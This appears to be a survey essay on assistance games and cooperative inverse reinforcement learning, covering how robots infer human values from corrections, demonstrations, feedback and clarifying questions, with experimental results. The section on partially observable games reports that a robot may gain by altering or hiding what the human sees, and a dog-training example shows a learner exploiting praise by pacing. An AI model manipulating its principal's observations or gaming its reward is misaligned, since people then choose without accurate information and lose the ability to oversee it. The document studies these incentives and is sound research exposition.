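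The task grows quickly with the number of features. If a situation has 20 features that can each be present or absent, there are about a million combinations. Someone who judged one every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need a year to judge them all. With ten more features, she would need a thousand years.

She could save time by giving each feature a weight and letting the robot add them up, but she would have to be sure her values really add up this way. The maze code doesn't help either, because here she has no answers to encode.

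Hadfield-Menell distinguishes information about how the world works from normative information, which is about how to value outcomes. A robot can get the first kind by observing the world, but for the second it depends on a narrow channel from people. He infers that the less normative information a robot has, the more it should restrain itself, for example by limiting how quickly it changes the world. Designers can use CIRL to find where restraint is necessary. If even the optimal pair of policies leaves the robot unsure about part of θ, better teaching won't remove that uncertainty, and the designer must allow more interaction before deployment.

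The inference is sensible, since a robot that changes little stays close to situations that people have already judged. But it is a principle rather than a theorem, and he gives no rule for how restrained the robot should be with a given amount of information. It also relies on the robot to recognise that it lacks information, and a robot may be very confident and still have left out what matters most.

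### A goal that is missing from the list

Hadfield-Menell cites Facebook as an example of an omission, because it measures how much people use the site but not how much they regret using it. He argues that such missing features account for many of the failures researchers worry about and some that have already happened.

Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem, because it only compares the candidates on the robot's list. Suppose a person keeps pushing a robot arm away from her body, but the robot's list only includes preferences about how high it carries a cup. Each push happens to lower the arm a little. If such a push has a probability of 0.02 for someone who wants the cup low and 0.01 for someone who wants it high, neither preference explains the push well. But after five pushes, a robot that started with even odds assigns a 97% probability to her wanting the cup low.

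Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, have the robot ask whether any candidate explains the push. Their test is efficiency. If she wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed straight down, and a hard sideways push was an odd way to do it. The robot works out the smallest force u* that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, compares it with the force u that she used, and estimates

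β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. In two dimensions, suppose that 3 units of downward force would have been enough. If she used 3.2 units, the estimate is 0.81, and the push makes sense as a request to lower the cup. If she used 10, mostly sideways, it is 0.01, and she was probably trying to correct something else.

The robot then compares this estimate with those from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, and calculates the probability that the push concerned something on its list. The higher this probability, the more the robot learns from the push, and it learns nothing if the probability is zero.

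To test the estimate, the researchers asked 12 people to push a robot arm as it carried a cup. The estimate was significantly higher when the robot's list of features included the one they were correcting. In a second study, also with 12 participants, the robot learned while people corrected it. When the relevant feature was missing from the list, the new method led to significantly less regret than ordinary learning, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. The two methods did equally well when the list included the feature.

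The method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the robot still doesn't know what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues say that ideally it would also identify the missing feature, but that a single correction provides very little information. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the idea to demonstrations as well and has the same limitation. The robot may also learn too little from a clumsy push, because it looks like one with an unknown purpose, and an exaggerated push that the person intended as a signal might look the same. Learning too little is usually safer than learning the wrong thing.

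A teacher who knows which features the robot lacks can do more. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, define teaching risk, which measures how bad a policy could be while still looking optimal to a learner that lacks some features. If the risk is low enough, standard IRL methods produce a nearly optimal policy. Haug et al. suggest that the teacher lower the risk by first giving the learner some of the missing features. To do this, she would have to know what the robot can't represent, and ordinary users have little way of finding that out.

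### Facts the human cannot see

A person who knows exactly what she wants may still choose badly if she can't see her options, as the home-buyer did when she couldn't see the flaws. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the human knows θ but either player may see only part of the state of the world. It finds that a robot with exactly the same goals as the human may have good reason to alter what the human sees.

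In one example, a person picks one of two computers for a job. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about the brand of processor. Later the robot will have to choose the type of computer for her. Suppose the right type is worth 10 points and the right brand 1, and both computers on offer have ordinary processors, but of different brands. If she takes the one she prefers, she reveals which brand she likes but not which type. The robot then has to guess the type, and earns 5 points on average instead of 10.

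She could use a code where choosing the first computer means "graphics" and choosing the second means "ordinary". She would get the wrong brand half the time, losing 0.5 points on average, but the robot would gain 5. However, she and the robot would need to have agreed on this code, and she would have to ignore her own preference between the computers in front of her.

The robot could instead make one of the computers look as if it had graphics processors. She would then choose by type without trying to teach, and the robot would learn what it needs to know with the same loss of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, under every optimal pair of policies, either the human gives up immediate reward to send a signal or the robot interferes with what she sees.

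This choice remains if only the robot can send messages freely, but if the human can too, they can do as well as possible without codes or interference. Emmons and colleagues add that real messages take time and effort, and that the two may misunderstand each other. Asking the human is easy for a single decision but becomes tiresome over hundreds. Still, the result is a strong argument for giving people a direct way to state their preferences, because a robot that has to learn from their choices has an incentive to set up situations in which they must choose.

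The human can also learn from interference. In another example, she sees which versions of a program are available, while the robot knows which will work with her other software. Suppose five are available and two work. If she picks at random, she succeeds 40% of the time. If the robot hides the three that don't work, she always succeeds. If she knows that the robot hides versions that don't work, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one.

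Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference in this broader sense, where the human takes the robot's whole policy into account. They also show that if she knows that policy, her beliefs about the world stay accurate on average even when the robot interferes. However, ordinary users rarely know the robot's policy.

Hiding things has a price as well. In a simulation, a human chose among five products after the robot had hidden some of them. Each player could see only part of what made a product valuable. The more the robot knew that she didn't, the more it gained by hiding products, but if it hid too many it threw away what she knew. When it had no private knowledge, it did best to hide none. (Human mistakes gave it a separate reason to simplify her choices.)

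### What θ could stand for

One defence of the original assumption is that a person need not be able to write θ down. Hadfield-Menell suggested to Filan that θ could be a welfare function in the moral philosophers' sense, a stable account of what would really be good for a person or what we would want a system to do overall. On this view, the tea drinker has a θ before she has tasted anything, and so does a person who has never imagined the robot's situation.

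He acknowledged that the connection between such a θ and what people do might be incredibly complicated, and that it may no longer be reasonable to say that the human observes θ at the start. If θ is her real welfare, her actions may depart from it through ignorance, habit or lack of imagination, and the robot needs a theory of all three to interpret them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result then applies in full, because the robot cannot work out from her behaviour alone which theory is right.

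Alternatively, θ could stand for what she wants from day to day. Her actions would then be much easier to interpret, but the assumption that θ never changes would be false. Neither reading supports both a fixed θ and a simple link between θ and behaviour, and most arguments for signalling rely on both.

### A task goal and everything a person values

The assumption is much more plausible for a single task. Someone who wants soup knows that she wants it, and nearly all the experiments on signalling have people or simulations convey something of this kind, such as a recipe, a shape or the colours of safe tiles. Their success is evidence that people can convey task goals, but only weak evidence about a full utility function, which covers things that nobody in the experiments had to know.

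Filan asked whether CIRL was meant for a narrow goal, such as designing a good computer processor, or for everything a person cares about. Hadfield-Menell answered that it was meant for both, and that the difference lies mainly in what the robot can do and where it will act. A robot that can only design circuits, and expects about ten measures of quality to matter, gains nothing by learning the human's views on friendship, so it asks only about circuits. If each measure had one of eight possible weights, the human could convey all ten weights in 30 bits, a tenth of what the maze required.

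He also warned that tasks tend to look narrower than they are. A processor design might have to account for environmental damage if people would use the chips to mine cryptocurrency. Similarly, the robot in Bobu and colleagues' example only had to carry a cup to a table, but the person also cared how close its arm came to her body. She could have stated the goal perfectly and still not mentioned this until the arm came too near. A more capable robot's actions will affect more of the things a person cares about but hasn't mentioned, so it needs to know more about her values to carry out the same simple request.

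## Do people teach through their actions, and how well?

A person who knows exactly what she wants still has to act in a way that lets the robot infer it. The simulated teachers calculated which actions would do this. To test whether people also choose such actions, psychologists give them a goal and compare how they pursue it alone with how they pursue it when someone is learning from them.

### Showing a task and doing it

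Milli and Dragan tested their robots on routes from the second of two experiments in *Showing versus Doing*. In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 59 people move across a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The researchers asked the other group to show the goal to a partner, and gave them a bonus based on how well that partner did after seeing the route.

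For two of the goals, the order of the moves mattered. For example, a person could go right and then up, or up and then right, but going right first also looked like the start of a route to another goal. Ho and colleagues model a teacher who chooses each route with probability proportional to

b<sup>α</sup>

where b is the belief in her true goal that a literal observer would have after seeing the route, and α measures how strongly she prefers clear routes. If one route would leave that belief at 0.9 and another at 0.6, she takes the clearer one 60% of the time at α = 1 and 88% of the time at α = 5.

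People who were showing the goal took the clearer route on 61% of these trials, and the others did so on 35%. The first group was therefore teaching, but still took a less clear route on about two trials in five. One reason may be that they had little to gain from the clearer route, since reaching the goal revealed which one it was.

On the way to the third goal, people who were showing also swerved more often, which the model doesn't predict. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have swerved to make it clearer that they meant to head directly for the goal. If a robot used their model to interpret people, the model would not explain these swerves.

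In the second experiment, with the coloured tiles, people had more to teach. Someone who walks straight to the goal reveals little about the colours they never step on. People who were showing the colours visited a greater variety of safe tiles than people who were just doing the task. They also revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10.

Going back makes sense as teaching. Suppose a person can continue equally quickly over an orange tile or a white one. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she picks orange half the time when it is safe and 12% of the time when it loses her 2 points. A literal observer who starts with even odds would be 81% sure that orange is safe after one such step and 95% sure after two.

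The two groups earned about the same number of points. White tiles and safe colours were all worth 0 and steps carried no penalty, so people could take detours to teach without losing points. The experiment shows that people teach when it doesn't reduce their reward, but it doesn't test the prediction of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that people will give up reward to teach.

### What learners got from it

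Ho and colleagues ran a standard IRL algorithm on the routes. The algorithm looks for the reward weights that make the observed behaviour most likely, without accounting for teaching. It recovered the true rewards better when people were showing rather than just doing. This is encouraging for robots that interpret actions literally, because nobody had told the participants how the algorithm worked.

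*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) analysed what appear to be the same people's routes in more detail. It simulated an observer that was initially unsure whether a person was teaching. The observer's final belief in the true reward function was 0.23 higher for people who were showing than for people who were not. The probability it assigned to their being teachers was only 0.09 higher, so a single route is weak evidence of whether someone is teaching.

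People also varied considerably. The researchers measured how much better a model of teaching explained each person's routes than a model of someone just doing the task. The average improvement was 13.5 for people who were showing and 3.5 for the others, but the standard deviations were 8.8 and 4.6, so the groups probably overlapped. This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's suspicion that some people who try to teach act much like people who don't.

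Human observers also benefited. When Ho and colleagues had new participants judge the colours from all 464 routes, the odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high if the route came from someone who was showing. An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right 82% of the time. This gain is modest but larger than the gain from telling observers to expect teaching, so the teacher's behaviour mattered more than the learner's expectations, as in Malik and colleagues' simulations.

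### Giving up points to teach

*Communication in Action* includes another experiment, in which people could lose points by teaching. Eighty people crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green tiles could carry them over the next square. "Strong" green tiles did so 75% of the time and "weak" ones 25% of the time.

All the participants knew whether their tiles were strong or weak. Forty-one of them also knew that a partner would watch and guess which kind they had. They would win 50 points if the partner guessed right and lose 50 if not.

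A jump towards a red tile loses 2.5 points on average if the green tiles are strong and 7.5 if they are weak. An attempt therefore suggests that the green tiles are strong, even if the jump fails. A right guess by the partner is worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so when the green tiles are strong, the attempt is worth its average loss if it raises the partner's chance of guessing right by more than 2.5 percentage points.

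People with a partner made 0.71 more jumps per round, and the odds that a jump risked a red tile were about 2.7 times as high. Ho and colleagues also simulated a teacher who thinks her partner learns only by counting how often jumps succeed. She jumps more than usual but has no reason to risk the red tiles. The participants did take such risks, which suggests that they expected their partners to consider why someone would attempt a risky jump.

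This is good evidence that people will accept a loss to teach. But the stakes were high, since the partner's guess could win or lose the teacher as many points as the goal was worth. The teacher was also conveying how the tiles worked rather than what the teacher wanted.

When 320 new participants watched the recordings, their odds of identifying the tiles correctly were about 2.3 times as high if the demonstrator had been teaching. Telling them that the demonstrator was teaching made no detectable difference.

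In both experiments, the demonstrators had first practised as learners, finding out for themselves which colours were safe or whether the green tiles were strong. This probably helped them see what a learner would need, whereas someone with a new household robot has never been in the robot's position.

People often announce that they are teaching, which could help a robot more than a better model of their routes. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an experimenter put a magnetic block on some paperclips. If he had first said "Look, watch this", four-year-olds later explored similar blocks more and tried harder to pick up paperclips with them. When he placed the block without addressing them, they responded much as they did when he seemed to drop it by accident. A robot that noticed such cues would have less need to guess whether a person was teaching.

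### Choosing where to start

A person can also teach by choosing which situation to demonstrate. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) compared people's choices with those of an algorithm that chooses demonstrations to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

One of the tasks has two kinds of terrain, and crossing a dark square uses ten times as much battery as crossing a light one. Suppose the learner knows only that crossing each kind of square loses between 0 and 1 point, with every combination equally likely. The teacher always takes the route with the smaller total loss, so the learner can infer a limit on the ratio between the two losses from each route she takes.

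| What the teacher demonstrates | What the learner can infer | Combinations still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 light squares rather than 4 dark | Dark is at least 2 times as bad | 25% |
| 36 light squares rather than 4 dark | Dark is at least 9 times as bad | 5.6% |
| The second route, and 4 dark squares rather than 44 light | Dark is 9 to 11 times as bad | 1% |

The best places for a teacher to start are those where the two routes are almost equally good. If one route is obviously better, she still behaves perfectly, but the learner finds out little from watching her.

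In simulations, learners needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on the first two tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two, to do as well with random starting places as with carefully chosen ones. All the demonstrations followed the best route, so the difference came entirely from where they started. A teacher can therefore help a learner by choosing better examples, without taking any worse actions.

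Cakmak and Lopes then asked people recruited online to teach one of four such tasks. Participants clicked on a starting square, and the program drew the best route from there. Some received advice based on the algorithm, which favours starting squares where the learner can see a choice between alternatives. People without the advice fell short of the best possible teaching, and those who received it chose more informative demonstrations.

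The factors of 16 and 8 compare the algorithm with random choice, so they don't measure how far people fell short. The experiment also made teaching easier than usual, because the program prevented mistakes along the route. Even so, the benefit of the advice suggests that some poor teaching comes from not knowing what helps the learner, which a designer can explain in a few sentences.

### Praise as a message

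People also teach by reacting to what a learner does. A learner can treat praise and scolding as a score to maximise, or as messages about what the teacher wants. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) predicted how people would teach each kind of learner and tested the predictions by having people train a virtual animal.

The difference matters because ordinary praise can reward a learner for never finishing. Suppose someone trains a dog to walk to a door by giving it 1 point for each step towards the door and taking away half a point for each step back. The task ends when the dog reaches the door.

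A dog that is one step away can finish for 1 point. It can also step back, losing 0.5, and then step forward again for another 1. If it discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, repeating this forever is worth

(−0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.1

points. A dog that maximises praise will therefore walk back and forth outside the door. To prevent this, the trainer would have to take away more than 0.71 points for a step back, or give more than 2.1 points for reaching the door. Few people would think to work this out.

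A dog that treats the feedback as a message avoids this problem. It takes praise to mean that its last step was right for the square it was on, and scolding to mean that the step was wrong. It therefore learns to walk towards the door from every square, and reaches it.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people reacted to single actions in one experiment and trained a learner over time in the other. In both, their feedback fitted the message interpretation better than the reinforcement one. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later compared the same two hypotheses in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* and also concluded that people use feedback to communicate.

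This supports one feature of CIRL, in which the robot treats human feedback as an action to interpret rather than as the reward itself. But the robot must still interpret it correctly. If it assumes that the amount of praise for each step equals that step's value to the human, it will infer a reward function under which walking back and forth is best, and then do so on her behalf. Silence is also ambiguous, because some trainers say nothing when the learner is right and others say nothing when it is wrong.

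Even when the robot interprets this kind of feedback correctly, it mainly learns which action is right in a given situation. It has to infer the reason separately before it can apply the lesson to other situations.

Mott and Solomon (2025) provide more recent evidence that people treat one another's punishments as messages. Their participants thought that different kinds of punishment conveyed different messages and changed behaviour to different degrees. Some recipients confused punishments aimed at them as a person with punishments aimed at their action. Predictions of their future behaviour depended on which kind they believed they had received, not which they had actually received. A robot could similarly misinterpret a scolding and behave wrongly as a result, but the experiments did not involve conveying a reward function to a machine.

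### Keys, trays and words

In the most recent of these experiments, people taught by arranging objects. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) had 60 people act as designers of small mazes in which fruit lay behind locked doors. Each designer knew which key opened which door, and placed the keys on trays for a user who didn't know this. Another 50 people then saw the designs and rated how likely each key was to open each door. Each person worked through ten of the 30 scenarios.

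A literal designer puts a key wherever it makes the user's walk shortest, and a literal user assumes that a key opens a door close to it. A pragmatic designer anticipates this and may accept a longer walk to avoid confusion. For example, suppose a key on one tray is a 6-step walk from either door. A literal user would give each door a 50% chance of being the right one. If a key on another tray is 7 steps from the right door and 10 from the wrong one, she would give the right door a 95% chance (with the model's sensitivity to distance set to 1).

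The researchers measured how closely each model's predictions matched what people did, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| People | Literal model | Pragmatic model |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Users | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The designers clearly considered what users would conclude. The evidence that users interpreted the designs pragmatically is weaker, because the literal model already predicted most of their answers, but some individual cases do suggest it. For example, when a key lay midway between two doors, users favoured door 2, apparently reasoning that a designer who meant door 1 would have used a tray on the left.

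These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the settings that best fitted the same data and showed users only the most common placement in each scenario, which removed any unusual designs. The correlations also don't show how often users identified the right door.

The experiment reverses the roles in CIRL, because the assistant (the designer) has the hidden information and the person being helped (the user) must learn it. Both already know that the user wants the fruit, so the designer conveys how the maze works rather than a reward function. The result makes it more plausible that people could anticipate a robot's conclusions, but the experiment doesn't test whether they can teach a robot what they want.

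People can also teach with words. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compares explanation with demonstration in a cooperative game where the teacher and learner may perceive different things. These differences harmed explanations more than demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. Hadfield-Menell described a similar trade-off between codes, which can carry a lot of information, and demonstrations, which are harder to misunderstand badly.

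### How much people have had to convey

In the experiment with coloured tiles, a perfect lesson identifies one of eight reward functions, which takes three bits. The first grid experiment required about 1.6 bits and the one with green tiles required one bit, whereas describing Hadfield-Menell's maze took 300 bits. A teacher can visit every safe colour in a short walk when there are only three colours, but with hundreds of features she would have to choose which ones the learner most needed to see. The experiments provide little evidence about how well people do that.

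The researchers also assigned the goals, because they could score a lesson only by comparing what the learner inferred with a known answer. The teachers therefore didn't have to teach preferences they hadn't worked out or didn't know they had. None of these studies measures how well people convey their own values.

The instructions also make it hard to tell whether people would teach without being told to. In the tile experiment, the researchers told participants to show their partner the safe colours and promised them a share of the benefit. CIRL predicts that the promised share alone should be enough to make people teach, which an experiment could test by offering it without mentioning teaching. Malik and colleagues' small pilot provides only weak evidence that people teach unprompted.

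Teachers in these experiments also knew a good deal about their learners. Ho and colleagues told demonstrators that their partner could not see the points and would use the lesson on a different grid. The partner was another person, so demonstrators could expect their partner to reason much as they did. A robot may interpret actions in ways its user would never guess. Designers can't fully solve this by giving the robot an accurate model of people, because no such ready-made model exists, as Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*.

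Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that users would give more useful demonstrations as they gained experience with how the robot learns. In Ho and colleagues' demonstration experiments, participants never saw what a learner had concluded from one route before choosing the next, so the results describe people's first attempts at teaching a stranger. Regular users of a robot might do considerably better, provided the robot shows them what it has learned.

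## Can the robot be built to need less teaching?

Designers can build a robot that learns from whatever people do anyway, since they can't count on users to teach well. The usual method is to fix a model of human behaviour and compute the robot's best response to it. This treats the human as part of the environment, as in Fern and co-workers' earlier model, with only the robot's actions left to plan.

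### Building a house the assistant can't see

Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on a much larger game than anyone had solved before. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. θ is the plan of the house, which gives the type of block that belongs in each cell, and only the person can see it. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. They gain 1 point for an action that brings the building closer to the plan and lose 1 for one that takes it further away.

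There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. If 10<sup>400</sup> houses were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,330 bits, over four times as many as Hadfield-Menell's maze required. But real houses are much more predictable. The assistant can help dig a foundation while knowing little about the rest of the plan, and needs detailed information only for things like the final decorations.

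Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for improving a policy by trial and error, produced assistants that barely helped. Most of the blocks they placed early in training were wrong, so they learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues developed instead, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can compute the result of any move from the rules of the game. The assistant can't, because the human's next action and the blocks that earn points are hidden from it. AssistanceZero's network therefore learns to predict both. Like AlphaZero's network, it also predicts which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

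Before each action, the assistant simulates possible continuations. In each one it tries an action, samples a human response from its predictions, and averages the reward over the houses it considers possible. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance that a certain empty place should contain stone and a 30% chance that it should stay empty. Placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance of stone were only 40%, the same action would lose 0.2 points on average, and the assistant would do better to leave the place empty and see what the human builds.

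The next table shows the results with a simulated human who imitated recorded players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a separate test, Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory of earlier steps. The assistant's share of the house fell from about 25% to slightly below zero, so its help depended on what it had inferred from the human's earlier actions.

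### Choosing a model of the human

The assistant can only be as good as the model of the human it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two learned to build houses for maximum reward, and one of these approximated the noisily rational human that most of the theory assumes. Three learned to imitate the recorded actions of five people, using either all 18 sessions or half of them. The last three, built with a method called piKL, combined imitation with planning.

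The table compares four of these models with people building alone. The prediction error is the cross entropy, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what people did.

| Model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reward, roughly noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximum reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
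| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that maximised reward built too fast and predicted people's behaviour badly. Models that only imitated people predicted them best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Adding planning brought their speed close to that of real people with little loss of accuracy. Assistants that trained with the reward-maximising models also did worst when paired with the other models. These results are evidence against using the noisily rational formula by itself in a task of this size, though it is convenient in small examples.

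None of these human models is designed to teach. The reward-maximising humans learned to build alone. The piKL humans plan as though the assistant will never do anything, so they can't choose a block for what the assistant will infer from it. The imitation part could have picked up a habit of teaching, since an experienced player acted as the assistant in half of the recorded sessions, but the planning doesn't encourage it. The modelled human is therefore essentially literal, and AssistanceZero is an approximate best response to her.

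The assistant still learned a good deal from the human's actions. In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, it had built the stone walls one block too high. The human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped to break the others. Her action may not have been meant as teaching, since she had to remove that block anyway to finish the house. But houses are regular enough that one correction can reveal the right height for a whole wall.

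### Sixteen builders

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the usual training for chat assistants, teaches a program to copy recorded examples of good assistance. Participants didn't know which assistant they had.

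People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

The result is good evidence that an assistant can help real people after training with a simulated human who doesn't teach. The participants were free to teach, but the study didn't measure whether they did, so it can't show how much more the assistant would have learned from a good teacher. The assistant reduced the need to convey θ, but the participants didn't have to work out what θ was, because they could see the plan of the house on the screen as a transparent blueprint.

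The comparison with the fine-tuned assistant is harder to interpret. That assistant was first trained on 10,000 simulated games, then learned to copy expert help from only nine recorded sessions. AssistanceZero practised the assistant's role for about 8 million steps in simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out the later stage of chat-assistant training, which uses human judgements of the assistant's behaviour, because they saw no easy way to apply it to the game. The study therefore doesn't show that assistance games would produce better chat assistants than the methods companies use now.

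### Arranging an informative choice

A robot that only watches has to wait for the human to do something informative. It can learn faster if it influences the situations she acts in. Suppose outcome A is worth 10 to her, C is worth 0, and B is in between. The robot can offer her a choice between B and a door that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. If she takes B when p is 0.6 but the door when p is 0.7, B must be worth between 6 and 7. She only has to choose what she prefers, while the robot finds situations where the options are almost equally good, a task Cakmak and Lopes gave to the teacher.

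Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, consider a robot that can create any transition probabilities and a human who always responds optimally. They prove that there is an environment in which her full policy reveals the reward function, except for its scale and zero point, which don't affect behaviour. The right environment depends on the reward function, so the robot can't simply pick it at the start, but it can test any particular guess in a single episode.

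Kleine Büning and colleagues call the assumption of complete control very strong. They also tested a robot with limited control, which could unlock two doors at a time in a grid maze where a simulated human was collecting three rewards. The robot learned much more about the rewards by changing the maze between episodes than by watching her repeatedly in the same one. However, such experiments take up the human's time and give the robot a reason to shape her situation for its own purposes, as in Emmons and colleagues' work on interference.

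### When a question is worth asking

Asking a question is often cheaper. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question by how much its answer is expected to improve the outcome:

E<sub>o</sub>[max<sub>y</sub> E(U(y) | o)] − max<sub>y</sub> E(U(y))

Here o is the human's answer, y is the robot's action, and U is the human's utility. The first term is the utility the robot can expect to achieve once it has the answer, and the second is the utility it can expect to achieve without asking.

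In the kitchen example from the first section, the robot saw tomatoes and was 84% sure the human wanted soup, so it expected 3.4 of a possible 4 points from cooking soup. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it gets the full 4, so asking gains about 0.6 points. After the robot sees bread, its best guess is a sandwich, but it is only 58% sure, so asking gains about 1.7 points. If being asked bothers her as much as losing 1 point, the robot should ask after bread but not after tomatoes.

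It could also cook its best guess and let her correct it. Suppose a correction loses 3 points in wasted time and ingredients.

| What the robot does | Expected points after tomatoes | Expected points after bread |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks its best guess, with no chance of correction | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Cooks its best guess and accepts a correction | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Asks first | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The robot's best plan after tomatoes is to start cooking and accept a correction if necessary, but after bread it is still better to ask. If the robot can't undo its action, only the first and last rows apply.

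A question can also reduce uncertainty without being useful. M R and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more, although the answer about the food might provide just as many bits of information.

A robot that only watches has a similar timing problem. *MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that must infer a goal early enough to be useful, but not so early that it commits to the wrong one and has to change course.

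### Language models that ask

Language-model assistants still rarely ask clarifying questions, according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026). One reason is that training typically rewards a model for its next reply, so it learns to answer an unclear request as it stands. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead trained a model on the long-term results of simulated conversations. In a study with 201 people, this raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

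M R and colleagues trained a small model to ask better questions. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user had the full description but could reveal a detail only in answer to a question. The model's reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

| Missing details recovered | Before training | After training |
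|---|---|---|
| Without asking | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| With one question per missing detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

Training did not improve the model's guesses, so the whole gain came from better questions, though these were also longer. When the trained model could choose when to stop asking, it usually stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

Seventy-six people then described a picture and answered questions for as long as they wanted. The trained model helped them match the picture significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time. This is stronger evidence than the simulations, though the people again had the target picture in front of them.

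Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the theory of assistance games to conversation. The user's intent θ is text the assistant can't see. The assistant uses a language model to write several guesses at θ and weigh them against the conversation so far. For each guess, it simulates how the user would answer a question or correct an action. It asks only if asking has a higher expected value than acting, after subtracting the effort for the user.

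In simulated household tasks with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", this assistant satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked did about six percentage points worse than the new one. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, the new assistant also asked less when users could correct its answers, whereas several other methods asked more. Ordinary reasoning models did not catch up when they reasoned for longer, and they tended to ask fewer questions.

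These results suggest that choosing good questions matters more than asking many. But the assistant failed to satisfy more than 40% of the preferences. It also looks only one step ahead, so it may miss a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it only with simulated users, and they call tests with real people an important next step.

These systems place a much lighter burden on the human than the original game does. M R and colleagues even instruct their simulated user never to volunteer information, which is the opposite of what a pedagogic human would do. The human still has to understand each question and know the answer.

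### What words add to actions

Questions and answers rely on language, a code that people already share. Language can also express things that are very hard to demonstrate. Suppose a vegetarian cooks dinner for a robot that starts with a 50% probability that she is vegetarian, and suppose meat eaters cook meatless dinners half the time. After five meatless dinners, the robot is 97% sure. She could have told the robot in one sentence, which would also have covered restaurants, shopping and dishes she never cooks.

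In 2022, Theodore Sumers and co-workers distinguished instructions, which tell the robot what to do, from descriptions, which tell it what is valuable. "Make soup" is an instruction. It may be all the robot needs for tonight's dinner, but it is little help in choosing tomorrow's. "I don't eat meat" is a description. They found that instructions work better when the robot has little freedom, and descriptions work better when it will have to act independently.

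Actions can in turn clarify words. Suppose the human puts bread on the table, which lowers the robot's probability that she wants soup to 0.42, and then asks for a bowl. If people who want soup ask for a bowl 60% of the time and people who want a sandwich do so 10% of the time, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.81. The calculation assumes that, given her goal, her choice of ingredient doesn't affect what she says. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-workers built an assistant that combines the two kinds of evidence in this way. It models the person as carrying out a joint plan, and uses a language model to estimate how likely she is to give a particular instruction under each plan.

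More recently, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), including Hadfield-Menell, argued in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that a fixed list of preferences doesn't suit open-ended dialogue, because people revise their goals as they talk. Their assistant keeps a ranked set of possible goals in ordinary language and updates it during the conversation, so it doesn't assume that θ is complete and unchanging. They report that this matches users' intentions better than methods that don't keep track of goals.

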